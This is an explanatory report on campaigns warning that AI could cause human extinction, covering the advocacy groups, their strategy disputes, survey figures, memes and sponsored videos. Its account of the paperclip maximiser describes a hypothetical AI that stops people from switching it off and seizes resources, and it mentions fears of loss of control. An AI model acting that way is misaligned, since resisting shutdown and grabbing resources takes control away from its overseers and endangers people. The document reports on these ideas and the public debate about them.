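# Public campaigns about the risk of human extinction from AI: memes, viral posts and translation

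## The campaigns and the groups that run them

Since 2023, a few advocacy groups have tried to persuade the public that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. They write books and open letters, hold street protests and post videos online. Some pay established video makers to present this message, and anonymous accounts spread it through memes, which are images, short phrases or clips that people copy and alter.

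The campaigns argue that AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks, and that nobody knows how to control such a system. If one came to pursue aims its makers never intended, people might no longer be able to correct or stop it (campaigners call this loss of control), and everyone could die. *Superintelligent AI*, the home page of the British campaign group ControlAI, opens with the line "Top experts say AI poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war". The terms "extinction risk" and "existential risk" usually also cover futures where people survive but permanently lose control of what happens to them. Experts disagree about how likely any of this is.

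In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 1,321 estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The gap between the two suggests that a minority gave very high numbers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported that most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. Both findings can be true, because a researcher may put the eventual risk at 5% and still think it is far off.

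Other critics object to the subject itself. Some critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* think that speculative futures distract people from harms AI already does, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, blames the AI industry for imposing the extinction story on everyone else. Even so, the question has moved from the margins into mainstream scientific and policy debate, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems, though someone can hold that view without expecting extinction.

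### From elites to the public

For most of the past decade, people worried about extinction from AI hardly spoke to the public and focused on elite institutions instead. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that rich donors from the technology industry spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to win those institutions over, mostly by funding nonprofits. People who came up through this network took jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government.

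Two short texts brought the argument to public attention in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter to ask every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, but no major laboratory paused. In May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a 22-word statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of prominent people signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most advanced systems. Signing didn't commit them to any specific action, which probably helps explain why they could do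 it. Campaigners have relied on the statement ever since, and ControlAI's line about nuclear war seems to derive from it.

Both texts were still lists of distinguished names. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, addressed ordinary readers more directly. In it, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have worked on the problem for many years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, all humans will die, so governments must stop everyone from building one. The book became a bestseller in the United States.

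A month later the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The first signatories included computer scientists, Prince Harry and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and more than 100,000 people eventually signed. Two and a half years earlier, the demand had been for a six-month pause, with no formal role for the public.

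In September 2026, people inside the industry began giving similar warnings publicly. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation and said the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger agreed on the social network X, and put the chance above 10% within ten years (BNN Bloomberg, *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn*, 2026). Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). Politicians in both main US parties reacted within days, and bills to ban superintelligence were already before lawmakers in the US and Britain that month (Perrigo, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

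The warnings came from researchers at the companies and made news around the world, so if public worry rose that autumn, it is hard to know how much the advocacy groups contributed.

### The groups

PauseAI is the group that organises street protests. Joep Meindertsma started it in 2023 as a server on the chat platform Discord, and it became a registered foundation in February 2024. Its members want a pause on the development of advanced general-purpose AI, under a binding international treaty. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, by two of the group's organisers, da Rui and Fournes, reported in mid-2026 that PauseAI had run on less than $600,000 since 2023, had national groups in more than 15 countries and received about 200 volunteer applications a month. The two were asking for donations at the time, so they had an interest in presenting the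 group favourably. They also mention "thousands" of supporters, which is hard to check. A firmer number is the hundred or so paying members of the French chapter, the first to support itself.

In the same appeal, Da Rui and Fournes warned that the money would run out in October 2026. They said they needed $300,000 a year just to survive. With about $1 million they could hire organisers and start work in Asia, where PauseAI has no organised presence, and with $3.5 million they could buy advertising for the first time. The British chapter costs around £100,000 a year to run, and by mid-2026 it had raised about £13,000 in two months, according to Manifund's *Core funding for PauseAI UK*.

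It is unclear whether donors closed the main funding gap. PauseAI was still active after the deadline and led a march through London on 21 November, but a march organised by volunteers is poor evidence of whether the staff are still being paid. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) puts the crowd at around 1,000, while *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, from the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, reports only "hundreds" walking from the BBC to Downing Street.

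PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders. On 13 April it held a rally at the Capitol in Washington that drew close to 100 people, according to *A future worth fighting for* by the Substack writer felixdesimone, who spoke at the rally. Advocates from 18 states met their members of Congress around the same time. PauseAI US gets part of its money from the Future of Life Institute, whose *PauseAI US* (2026) records a recommended grant of $200,000 for work on public awareness.

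ControlAI, a British nonprofit, wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Its founder and chief executive, Andrea Miotti, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that there is a "massive awareness gap with the public". The group's staff brief lawmakers and pay YouTube creators for videos. It is far less interested than PauseAI in marches or local chapters.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the oldest of the groups. Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000, and for most of its history its staff did technical research on how to make a very powerful AI safe. They came to think that this research would not succeed in time, and in 2024 the institute turned to policy and public communication. The book is the best-known result. MIRI's researchers also draft treaty proposals. One of these, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*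 (2025), is based on the premise that a halt would have to bind all the relevant companies and governments together. In December 2025 MIRI opened its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million, ten times what PauseAI had spent since its founding.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has far more money than PauseAI. The physicist Max Tegmark and others founded it in 2014, and in 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it tokens worth about $665 million on paper. FLI organised the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement, and it also pays other people to communicate. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that it has funded 30 projects through a digital media programme and planned to spend $100,000 a month on it. PauseAI spent about $600,000 in total over about three years.

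The Seismic Foundation is a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety. It contributes research on what different audiences already worry about and where extinction ranks among those worries, and it has no members to mobilise.

### Reach, belief, salience and action

Much of the confusion about whether these campaigns "work" comes from treating different measures of success as one, when a campaign can succeed on one measure and fail on the others.

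Reach is the number of times people are shown or view a message. The trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the dangers of superhuman AI, had 5.8 million views on YouTube by the spring of 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. That figure counts some people more than once and doesn't measure what any of them thought afterwards. Campaigners and their funders quote reach most often because it is the easiest thing to measure.

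About two-thirds of respondents in a US poll said there was a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The poll came out in the week after the Anthropic researchers' warnings. A single poll like this cannot show whether people's answers reflect a campaign, the news or what they would have thought anyway. To isolate a campaign's effect, researchers need a survey experiment, in which they show different messages to randomly chosen groups and then compare their answers.

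Salience is how highly someone ranks an issue against others they care about. A person may agree that AI could kill everyone and still vote on the price of food. The Seismic Foundation found that the public ranked existential risk last among possible concerns about AI, behind job losses and the effect on human relationships, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. That finding and the two-thirds in the poll can both be true, because belief and salience are different. The comparison is rough, since Seismic's research is older than the poll and asked a different question. Still, one would expect such a gap if many people find the danger plausible but remote.

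People who worry about AI can write to a representative, give money, join a group, march or change their vote, but going from worry to action is hard. *Warum die Sorge vor KI nur wenige Menschen auf die Straße treibt*, an article in the German newspaper Walsroder Zeitung on why concern about AI brings so few people onto the streets, profiles Benjamin Schmidt, who made the rare choice to give up a doctorate in bioinformatics and become an activist with PauseAI.

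In 1986 the sociologist Doug McAdam studied the applicants to Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. All of them already believed in the cause. According to da Rui and Fournes's summary, those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in whether they knew other participants and had organised before, and strength of conviction mattered less. If the same holds for AI, a video could convince many people and recruit almost none of them. But Freedom Summer asked people to risk their lives, and most of what the AI groups ask for is much easier. PauseAI has a tool that lets supporters send a personalised email to a politician in under a minute, and its French chapter estimates that people sent more than 1,000 this way in one campaign. Knowing other participants may matter much less for actions like this.

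People can also protest against AI without believing that it will cause human extinction. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on da Rui and Fournes' appeal, guessed that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other grievances about AI. PauseAI organised its London march of February 2026, which drew about 300 people, together with groups that campaign on present-day harms. Mills reported that hundreds marched through London with Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug on 5 December, and that the growth of data centres was among their chief complaints. Attendance at a protest against AI is therefore a poor measure of how many of the protesters expect AI to kill them.

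## Four views of what the public should be told

Fear of extinction and anger about data centres mix at these protests partly because the organisers disagree about what to say. Some want to talk only about extinction. Others think people only act on things that already worry them, such as their jobs or their children. There are also people who accept the danger but think mass campaigns will make it harder to deal with, and critics who think the extinction claim is speculation or marketing that nobody should spread.

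### Say plainly that AI could kill everyone

ControlAI has set out its case as a chain of explicit claims. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, start from the goal of an international ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI) and work backwards. The argument runs roughly like this:

- A ban would be expensive. Countries would give up economic and military advantages and would have to pressure unwilling governments to join. Leaders will only accept that if they feel pressure from all over society, since they can ignore a small faction.
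- The pressure has to be about extinction. People who vaguely dislike AI will settle for half-measures that leave companies free to build superintelligence.
- Most people, lawmakers included, have never heard anyone explain the danger in plain terms.
- When someone does explain it, most people find it easy to grasp, and almost nobody wants to die.
- So campaigners should tell as many people as possible that superintelligence could kill everyone and that governments should prohibit it.

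A lot depends on the claim that people simply haven't heard about the risk. ControlAI's staff have met lawmakers more than 300 times, and they report that most of these lawmakers didn't know about the 2023 statement on extinction. In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026), Gabriel Alfour divides campaigning into getting attention, giving information, persuading and prompting action. He concludes from these meetings that persuading is the easiest of the four, so easy that ControlAI mostly skips it.

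One reader replied that this only holds for easy actions. A politician might sign a vague statement after a single briefing, but would not vote for a law that costs an industry a fortune without sharing the worldview behind it. Alfour answered that he wants a sequence of public acts, each harder than the last.

Miotti and colleagues also expect less organised opposition than most political campaigns face, because extinction would kill people of every party and income. This seems too optimistic, since people who think the risk is negligible will see only harm in a ban and have good reason to fight it. They are more modest about their own chances of success, which they put at about 10% with $50 million a year and about 30% with $500 million. They say these figures come mostly from gut feeling.

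Nate Soares is more concerned with how people talk. He argues in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, written a few months before his book with Yudkowsky came out, that listeners pick up on social cues and will treat extinction as an embarrassing topic if the speaker does. He would prefer people to speak as if the worry were obvious and respectable, given how many Nobel laureates and heads of AI companies share it. He uses "courage" to mean saying what one believes, and he grants that an arrogant tone can backfire.

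Soares also thinks that timid demands look suspicious. His example is SB 1047, a Californian bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for stronger rules. He thinks politicians sensed that people who really believed everyone was going to die would ask for more than an annual report, and so took the bill for an attempt to rig an ordinary industry. The governor vetoed it. A friend of Soares who had helped write the bill concluded instead that a slightly weaker version might have become law, and Soares admits that the episode fits both readings.

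His better evidence is how early readers responded to the book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements, and five gave strong praise. But most of the elected officials and AI researchers they asked declined to comment, and they reached many of the other endorsers through acquaintances. This is decent evidence that some prominent people respond well to a blunt book, but much weaker evidence of how strangers respond to a ten-second clip.

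PauseAI has much the same message but puts more emphasis on organising the people who agree with it. Da Rui and Fournes argue that politicians can believe in the danger and still do nothing, because acting would use up political capital and no voters are asking for it. They report that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them at a conference in Brussels and asked for more public support. They also think a movement needs one clear demand, though they say they would stop calling for a pause if they found a better way to prevent catastrophe.

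The two groups differ about where a conversation should begin. PauseAI's *Core messaging and talking points* advises spokespeople to start with AI that people already see, such as systems that write emails or replace customer service workers, rather than with science fiction. They should then explain that companies are building far more powerful systems. ControlAI is stricter, and Miotti and colleagues count it as a failure if its staff spend time pushing topics like job loss.

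### Start with jobs and children

The Seismic Foundation's researchers agree that AI might cause extinction and that governments won't act without public pressure, but they don't think warning people about extinction is the way to create that pressure.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners should start from the worries many people already have about what AI will do to work and relationships, use them to push AI up the political agenda, and then ask for rules that also restrain the most dangerous systems. They reason that politicians respond to the public on issues the public ranks highly, while lobbyists and officials mostly get their way on other issues, and AI ranks low. They add that warnings of extinction have had three years of prominent coverage without producing a mass movement, and they cite Seismic's own message test,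 in which extinction came last.

They give three psychological reasons why people don't respond to talk of extinction.

The first is that people avoid thoughts of death. According to terror management theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s, reminders of death make people anxious, and they defend themselves by clinging to their existing worldview and playing down or rejecting what they have heard. People would then notice a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* but soon stop paying attention. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that people who work on AI safety are unusually able to think about death and still work effectively, which would explain why they overrate the message.

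People are also bad at imagining exponential growth. In the old chessboard story, a ruler agrees to give one grain for the first square, two for the second, four for the third and so on. That sounds like little, but the 64 squares add up to about 18 billion billion grains. Even well-educated people who know about this bias underestimate such growth. Many warnings assume that AI will help to build better AI, so that progress keeps speeding up. Someone who pictures steady progress instead will find a catastrophe within a few years unrealistic.

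The last barrier is that nobody has lived through anything like an AI takeover, and people engage more easily with information they can relate to their own lives. The closest thing most people have is films like *The Terminator*, which make the danger feel like fiction.

The researchers admit that they are inferring from other fields and have no direct experiments on how these effects operate with AI. The self-reference effect, as they define it, is a finding about memory, so it doesn't by itself show that people become more willing to act. The problem with exponential growth also looks avoidable, since a campaigner can say "within ten years" instead of explaining the curve.

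Their example from nuclear war raises a harder problem. They cite *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack, as a case where the media did mobilise the public, and say it succeeded because viewers could relate it to Hiroshima and the Second World War. That addresses the need for a personal reference point, but if reminders of death make people stop paying attention, a film about mass death should have failed anyway.

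Seismic and ControlAI also disagree about the facts. ControlAI says the public hasn't heard the warning, while Seismic says the public has heard it and hasn't responded. Seismic points to Google searches for "AI extinction", which stayed very low through all the famous open letters. But low search numbers are consistent with both claims, because people don't search for things they have never heard of.

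Even if nearer harms do bring people in, the resulting rules may not help with extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues hope for safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Lawmakers might adopt all of these after, say, a teenager's suicide, and the rules would also apply to far more dangerous systems. The researchers compare this to how worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy supply grew into environmental policy. They accept that the process could also stall at something shallow, like age limits on chatbots. Miotti and colleagues at ControlAI draw the opposite lesson from the same history. They think environmentalists welcomed anyone with warm feelings about nature, lost their focus, and ended up opposing nuclear power, which would have helped with climate change.

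*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder new to the field, offers a closer precedent. After the British teenager Molly Russell died, her father spoke publicly about the harmful content that Instagram's algorithm had been promoting, and a coroner found that online content had contributed to her death. The Online Safety Act, which eventually followed, went far beyond the content she had seen, and ministers can keep extending it. In this model, the public makes an issue impossible to ignore and experts write the rules. The case is a good example of a narrow grievance producing a broad law, but the Act regulates services that already exist, and it is a big step from there to banning a technology nobody has built yet.

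The organisers in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* ("normies" are ordinary people outside the AI safety scene) favour a similar strategy for somewhat different reasons. John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the AI Risk Network, is still mainly worried about extinction, but thinks campaigners have to reach that subject by "side roads". He imagines a family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about AI at work, a data centre is going up behind the school, and nobody knows what the teenager is doing on ChatGPT. Sherman would take up all of these worries.

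Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that people who fear extinction will never match the AI industry's money and influence, so they need powerful allies, who will bring their own causes. This would be a reason to form a coalition even if all three psychological barriers turned out to be weak. McCoy calls jobs, surveillance and data centres the "symptoms" and sees the underlying problem as a group of billionaire investors and executives who answer to nobody. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* also picks concentrated power as the common ground, and proposes seeking allies in unions, churches and town halls.

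Akshyae Singh, who co-founded an accelerator for people who make videos about AI safety, objects to who is speaking about the issue. He grew up in India and doubts that people who have never heard from anyone like him will come up with solutions that benefit him. He thinks a broader movement would be fairer as well as bigger.

### Work through experts, or campaign more carefully

For years, many people who feared superintelligence deliberately avoided publicity. Transformer reports that they worried attention might set off a race to build it. The worry had some basis, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*, meant as a warning, helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. Now that several companies are openly racing, this reason for keeping quiet mostly no longer applies.

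The fullest recent case against a mass movement comes from Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, published two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Anton Leicht writes about AI policy, and he is addressing people who want safety policy to succeed. He thinks they have two assets, the credibility of their experts and a public that already favours regulation, and that a movement would put both at risk. His argument goes:

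- Nobody knows yet which policies will work, and the answer changes with the technology. Movements can't keep up, because members treat a change of demand as betrayal. If one had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, its demand would be unworkable today.
- Nobody can see the risk of extinction going down. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because deaths on the road told them how they were doing.
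- Most people who dislike AI have other reasons for it, so a movement that needs numbers will drift towards those.
- Politicians take spontaneous support as a sign of a wider public mood. If they find out that donors organised some of it, they will discount all of it.
- Opponents will blame the experts for whatever the protesters do, especially if the same donors pay for both.
- So donors and policy organisations should stay away from movement-building. Experts should carry on with research, advice and negotiation, and narrow groups that really represent somebody should supply the political support.

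His model for such a group is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on legislation against child sexual abuse material. He suggests other groups for workers, or for artists worried about copyright. Leicht would also use present-day concerns, then, but he disagrees with McCoy about gathering them into one movement.

Leicht's main example is the attempt in 2025 to stop American states from making their own AI laws. Ninety-nine senators voted to drop the idea, and he thinks they did so because the public opposition looked genuine. If advocacy groups had visibly organised it, supporters of the ban on state laws could easily have dismissed it. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has since made a similar argument, blaming a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for negative feeling about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. It is unclear whether many politicians believe him.

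The point about changing demands seems weaker than the rest. It applies to limits tied to a particular model or amount of computing power, which can go out of date in a way that "don't build superintelligence" doesn't. Leicht wrote that the movement had no goal as ambitious as Britain leaving the European Union, but within two months the Statement on Superintelligence had set one out.

In reply to the concern about drift, da Rui and Fournes say that PauseAI's national chapters sign a charter and that the central organisation can take away their right to use the name. This might prevent drift in the chapters, but it can't stop a broader public backlash. McCoy answers instead that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and that whichever groups are organised will shape the result. Leicht conceded to Transformer that there is a "huge epistemic gap" between insiders and everyone else, and that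 he has no solution to it.

*The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, a forum post from early 2025, makes almost the reverse complaint. It dismisses further efforts to persuade researchers and officials, because they have already made up their minds. It favours reaching the general public, but objects that campaigners were doing this badly. It argues that persuasion works best on people who know little about a subject, and on the first attempt. A bad introduction is therefore worse than none, because it leaves people knowing more and harder to persuade.

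The post's example of what not to do is AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes, an anonymous account on X that constantly calls AI models "shoggoths" without explanation. Shoggoths are shapeless monsters from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, and insiders use the name as a joke about what lies behind a chatbot's friendly manner. A stranger won't get the joke and may decide that only frightened fanatics care about the subject.

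PauseAI's protests have drawn similar criticism. A protest is supposed to show onlookers that many other people agree with them, so that more join the next one. Before the public knows about an issue, a small protest mostly makes it look like a fringe obsession.

Readers of the post disagreed with much of this. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that has worked to inform the public since 2021, thought that online campaigning, including the meme account, did more good than harm, partly because journalists are on X too. A PauseAI organiser argued that small protests are the only way to get to big ones. Someone else remembered large protests over internet piracy law and a new railway station in Stuttgart that had not grown out of smaller ones. Someone replied that southern Germany had a long history of environmental protest to draw on.

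The organiser also said attendance in San Francisco had stayed at about 25 to 40. London's marches seem to have grown during 2026, but the Anthropic researchers' warnings came between the marches, so the news may have contributed more to the growth than earlier protests did.

Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the large sums going to opposing sides have polarised the field. She worries that policymakers now treat AI safety as something to embrace or push back against, just when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention.

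If she is right, ControlAI's hope that the risk of extinction will unite everybody looks doubtful. The Future of Life Institute can point to Steve Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, who both endorsed a declaration on AI. But the declaration covered broader aims, such as making AI companies accountable, and its supporters don't necessarily expect AI to kill everyone.

### Reject the message

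Some critics think campaigners shouldn't tell the public this at all, partly because nobody can know it. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an older forum post, cites forecasting research to argue that experts consistently overestimate dangers from their own field and that forecasts more than ten years out are almost useless for policy. It adds that humans have never gone extinct, so the base rate is zero. On this view, governments have limited resources and shouldn't halt progress over a risk nobody can measure.

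The argument about the ten-year horizon is somewhat weaker now, because many of the warnings are about the next ten years. The base rate isn't much comfort either, as the post partly concedes, because any species that can check its own history will find that it has never gone extinct.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist, made a more specific objection in September 2026, the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he complains that the company's researchers say "AI" when they mean one type of program, the agent, which repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and carries it out. Millions of programmers use agents without much trouble. The alarming ones run for days unsupervised, with hacking tools, a model whose safeguards have been removed, and few limits on what they can do.

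Newport concludes that companies should stop building agents based on language models. He doesn't believe these agents can become superintelligent on their own, because the models' abilities are more uneven and limited than the publicity suggests. He guesses that the companies build them anyway out of a quasi-religious belief that superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it. He thinks the public should be angry about this. He approves of a call to boycott the companies' products and suggests that Congress might step in next.

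The words "on their own" limit Newport's argument. Even if he is right about language models, other designs might go further, and he asserts the limits of present designs more than he argues for them. He also gives no figures for his claim that Anthropic and OpenAI could drop this work with almost no effect on revenue. Although he is scornful of talk about extinction, he, like the campaigners, wants companies to stop making their most autonomous systems more powerful.

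Others suspect that the whole story is marketing. They argue that talk of extinction makes AI products sound impressive and could frighten governments into passing rules that only big companies can afford to follow. Some people who accept the danger share part of this suspicion. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy* accuses the AI companies of overselling how close they are to human-level AI to attract investment.

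ControlAI makes the opposite complaint, that the companies play down the risk of extinction. Miotti and colleagues recall a Senate hearing at which a senator asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whether he had jobs in mind when he called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence. Altman then talked about employment. Both complaints could be fair, since a company can gain by saying that its product will soon be enormously powerful but lose by saying that it will kill people. A warning that helps a company's business can also still be true.

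The objection from AI ethics is more political. In *The Siren Song of AI Safety*, Brian Chen, policy director at the research institute Data & Society, agrees that AI should be safe and praises the people who work on privacy and bias. But he distrusts "AI safety" as a political banner. He fears that it will produce a bureaucracy of audits and evaluations that leaves the companies' endless appropriation of data unquestioned. This is also awkward for Seismic, because its researchers hope to get audits and tests.

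The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, which studies the social effects of automated systems, describes in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) why the extinction claim is so hard to treat as one concern among several. Its proponents say that the danger "dwarfs the significance of all other problems", and that people must prevent it in advance because a superintelligence would act too fast for anyone to respond. AlgorithmWatch sees this reasoning reflected in funding, including $336 million from Open Philanthropy for AI safety research. Anyone who accepts the premise will treat every present harm as less important, which helps explain why critics who say that extinction talk distracts from those harms object to the message itself.

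### What they disagree about

Some of this comes down to values, such as how much a small chance of extinction should count against certain harm today. But a good deal of it is about facts:

- How likely is AI to cause human extinction, and how soon?
- Has most of the public never heard the warning in plain terms, or have people heard it and moved on?
- Do reminders of death make people reject the message, and does hedging make them doubt it?
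- Does hearing about extinction change what people believe, and for how long?
- Which opening gets more people to do something, extinction or a harm closer to home?
- Do people who join over jobs or data centres come to care about extinction, or do they pull the movement towards their own concerns?
- Can rules written for present harms restrain much more powerful systems?
- Does a baffling meme or a tiny protest make people harder to persuade later?
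- Do politicians respond more to experts or to voters, and do they discount support that advocacy groups have organised?
- Does talk of extinction help AI companies or hurt them?

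## How memes, videos and viral posts reach people

Whether people see a campaign message depends a lot on its format. Supporters share memes with each other, campaign groups pay video makers to reach viewers they couldn't attract on their own, and very occasionally a post spreads far enough to reach people with no interest in AI.

### Memes

The anonymous X account AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes is probably the largest source of memes about extinction from AI. Some people who worried about extinction jokingly started calling their cause "AI notkilleveryoneism" because "AI safety" had come to cover everything from biased hiring software to rude chatbots. Victor Li and other contributors collected memes, mostly from this account, for AISafety.info, a website that answers questions about the dangers of advanced AI. Anyone can suggest more through a shared document.

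The account's followers spread many of its memes by reposting them or making new versions, which their own followers may then see. But people tend to follow others who share their interests, so a meme can be reposted many times without reaching anyone new. Visitors to AISafety.info were presumably already looking for information on the subject.

How much a stranger understands of a meme depends on what they already know. Drawings of the shoggoth usually show a huge mass of eyes and tentacles holding up a small smiling mask. The monster stands for a language model after pretraining, the first stage of its training, in which it learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. The mask stands for a later stage, in which people rate the model's answers and developers adjust it to give more of the kind those people rated highly. The argument is that this later training makes the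 model polite, but nobody can tell how deep the change goes, so a friendly chatbot may not be safe.

To understand this from the drawing, a newcomer has to recognise the monster, know about both stages of training, and know that developers don't write a model's behaviour by hand and can't fully explain it. According to *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, most people don't know that last fact. They assume that a chatbot is ordinary code that programmers wrote and understand, so to them the drawing just shows a computer program drawn as a monster. Two plain sentences about how developers make these systems would probably help them more than the drawing.

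Insiders easily forget this. One commenter on that same post, which included a complaint about unexplained shoggoths, asked a chatbot about the history of protests and reported what "the shoggoth" had answered.

The paperclip maximiser is easier for newcomers to understand because it is a story. In it, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2003, someone gives a very capable AI the single goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The AI gathers metal and energy, stops people from switching it off (since that would mean fewer paperclips), and eventually uses up the planet and everyone on it. Once people know the story, a picture of a paperclip is enough to remind them of it.

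The paperclip story combines two ideas. The first is that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very intelligent system could have any goal, including a stupid one. The second is that almost any goal, if an AI pursues it hard enough, gives it reason to seize resources and remove whatever is in its way. Goertzel (2026), a critic of the people who rely on these ideas, summarises them in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*. Someone who sees only the paperclip may take it as a literal prediction about paperclips, or wonder why such an intelligent machine would have such a silly goal. Bostrom chose a trivial goal to show that the machine doesn't need to hate anybody to be dangerous. The meme also doesn't explain what this has to do with ChatGPT, which nobody built around one written goal, and a newcomer may reasonably ask.

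"P(doom)" is the shortest of these memes. It is written like a probability and means a person's own estimate of the chance that AI will end in disaster. People swap these numbers, list them and tease each other about them. A newcomer might not realise that the number is a personal judgement, whereas a figure for road deaths is based on counting. The word "doom" is also vague. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% was for AI killing all humans within the next decade. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, gave 10% to 20% for a catastrophe. The two numbers could appear on the same list although they may be estimates of different outcomes.

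Still, p(doom) seems to get into newspapers more easily than a drawing. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory recalled that when Hinton raised his estimate from 10% to "10 to 20%" in an interview, the change itself made the news. He also thinks extinction warnings on X have reached people outside their usual audience, because some of Yudkowsky's posts have had millions of views. That is decent evidence that Yudkowsky can reach those people, but he has been well known for years, so it is little evidence that an anonymous account posting jokes can too.

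Strangers also interpret a campaign's message through their own experience of AI. Another commenter on *The Sorry State* described employees whose bosses make them use AI tools that don't work, raise their targets, and then blame them for the results. These employees dislike AI, but a campaigner who tells them it is becoming immensely powerful sounds to them just like the boss. A cartoon of an all-powerful monster has the same problem, and no room for an explanation. The post recommends comedians, newspapers and podcasts with a broad audience instead.

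### Paid videos

Campaign groups have mostly used YouTube and TikTok to reach a broad audience, and they usually pay people who are already popular there. ControlAI has drawn far more views this way than through its own YouTube channel. The channel's videos drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. A single paid collaboration with a creator drew 1.6 million, and an episode of Hank Green's science programme SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million.

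The difference comes mostly from the audience. SciShow's viewers have been watching for years, and many of them will click on a new episode whatever it is about. ControlAI pays to reach these viewers, including those who didn't choose the topic, which is useful to a group that thinks most people have never heard the warning. But many of them will be less interested than someone who searched for a video about superintelligence, and a view count doesn't show how many stayed to the end.

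Green also keeps his own opinions. He said in a statement that he wants his audience to hear a variety of views and that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he added that he is a very optimistic person. His own channel has carried unsponsored interviews with critics of the AI companies' hype and with a co-writer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A regular viewer may therefore hear both the warning and his doubts about it.

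Groups mostly approach science educators and people who already make videos about AI. The Inquirer mentioned Veritasium, a YouTube channel with more than 20 million subscribers, and Catherine Goetze, who gives tips on TikTok about using AI. Some of the resulting videos explain how researchers measure AI progress, or show existing systems doing something unexpected, and don't discuss extinction. The total views for "AI safety videos" therefore overstate how often people heard that AI could kill everyone.

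Funders are also trying to increase the number of creators. The Future of Life Institute pays for projects through its digital media programme, while the Frame Fellowship in Berkeley, California, trains people who already have an audience. For eight weeks, its dozen or so fellows have to make at least 60% of their content about AI's effects on society. Most were new to the subject. They included former climate activists and someone who had made videos about books. A video about automation at work counts towards the 60%, so a fellow could meet the requirement without mentioning extinction.

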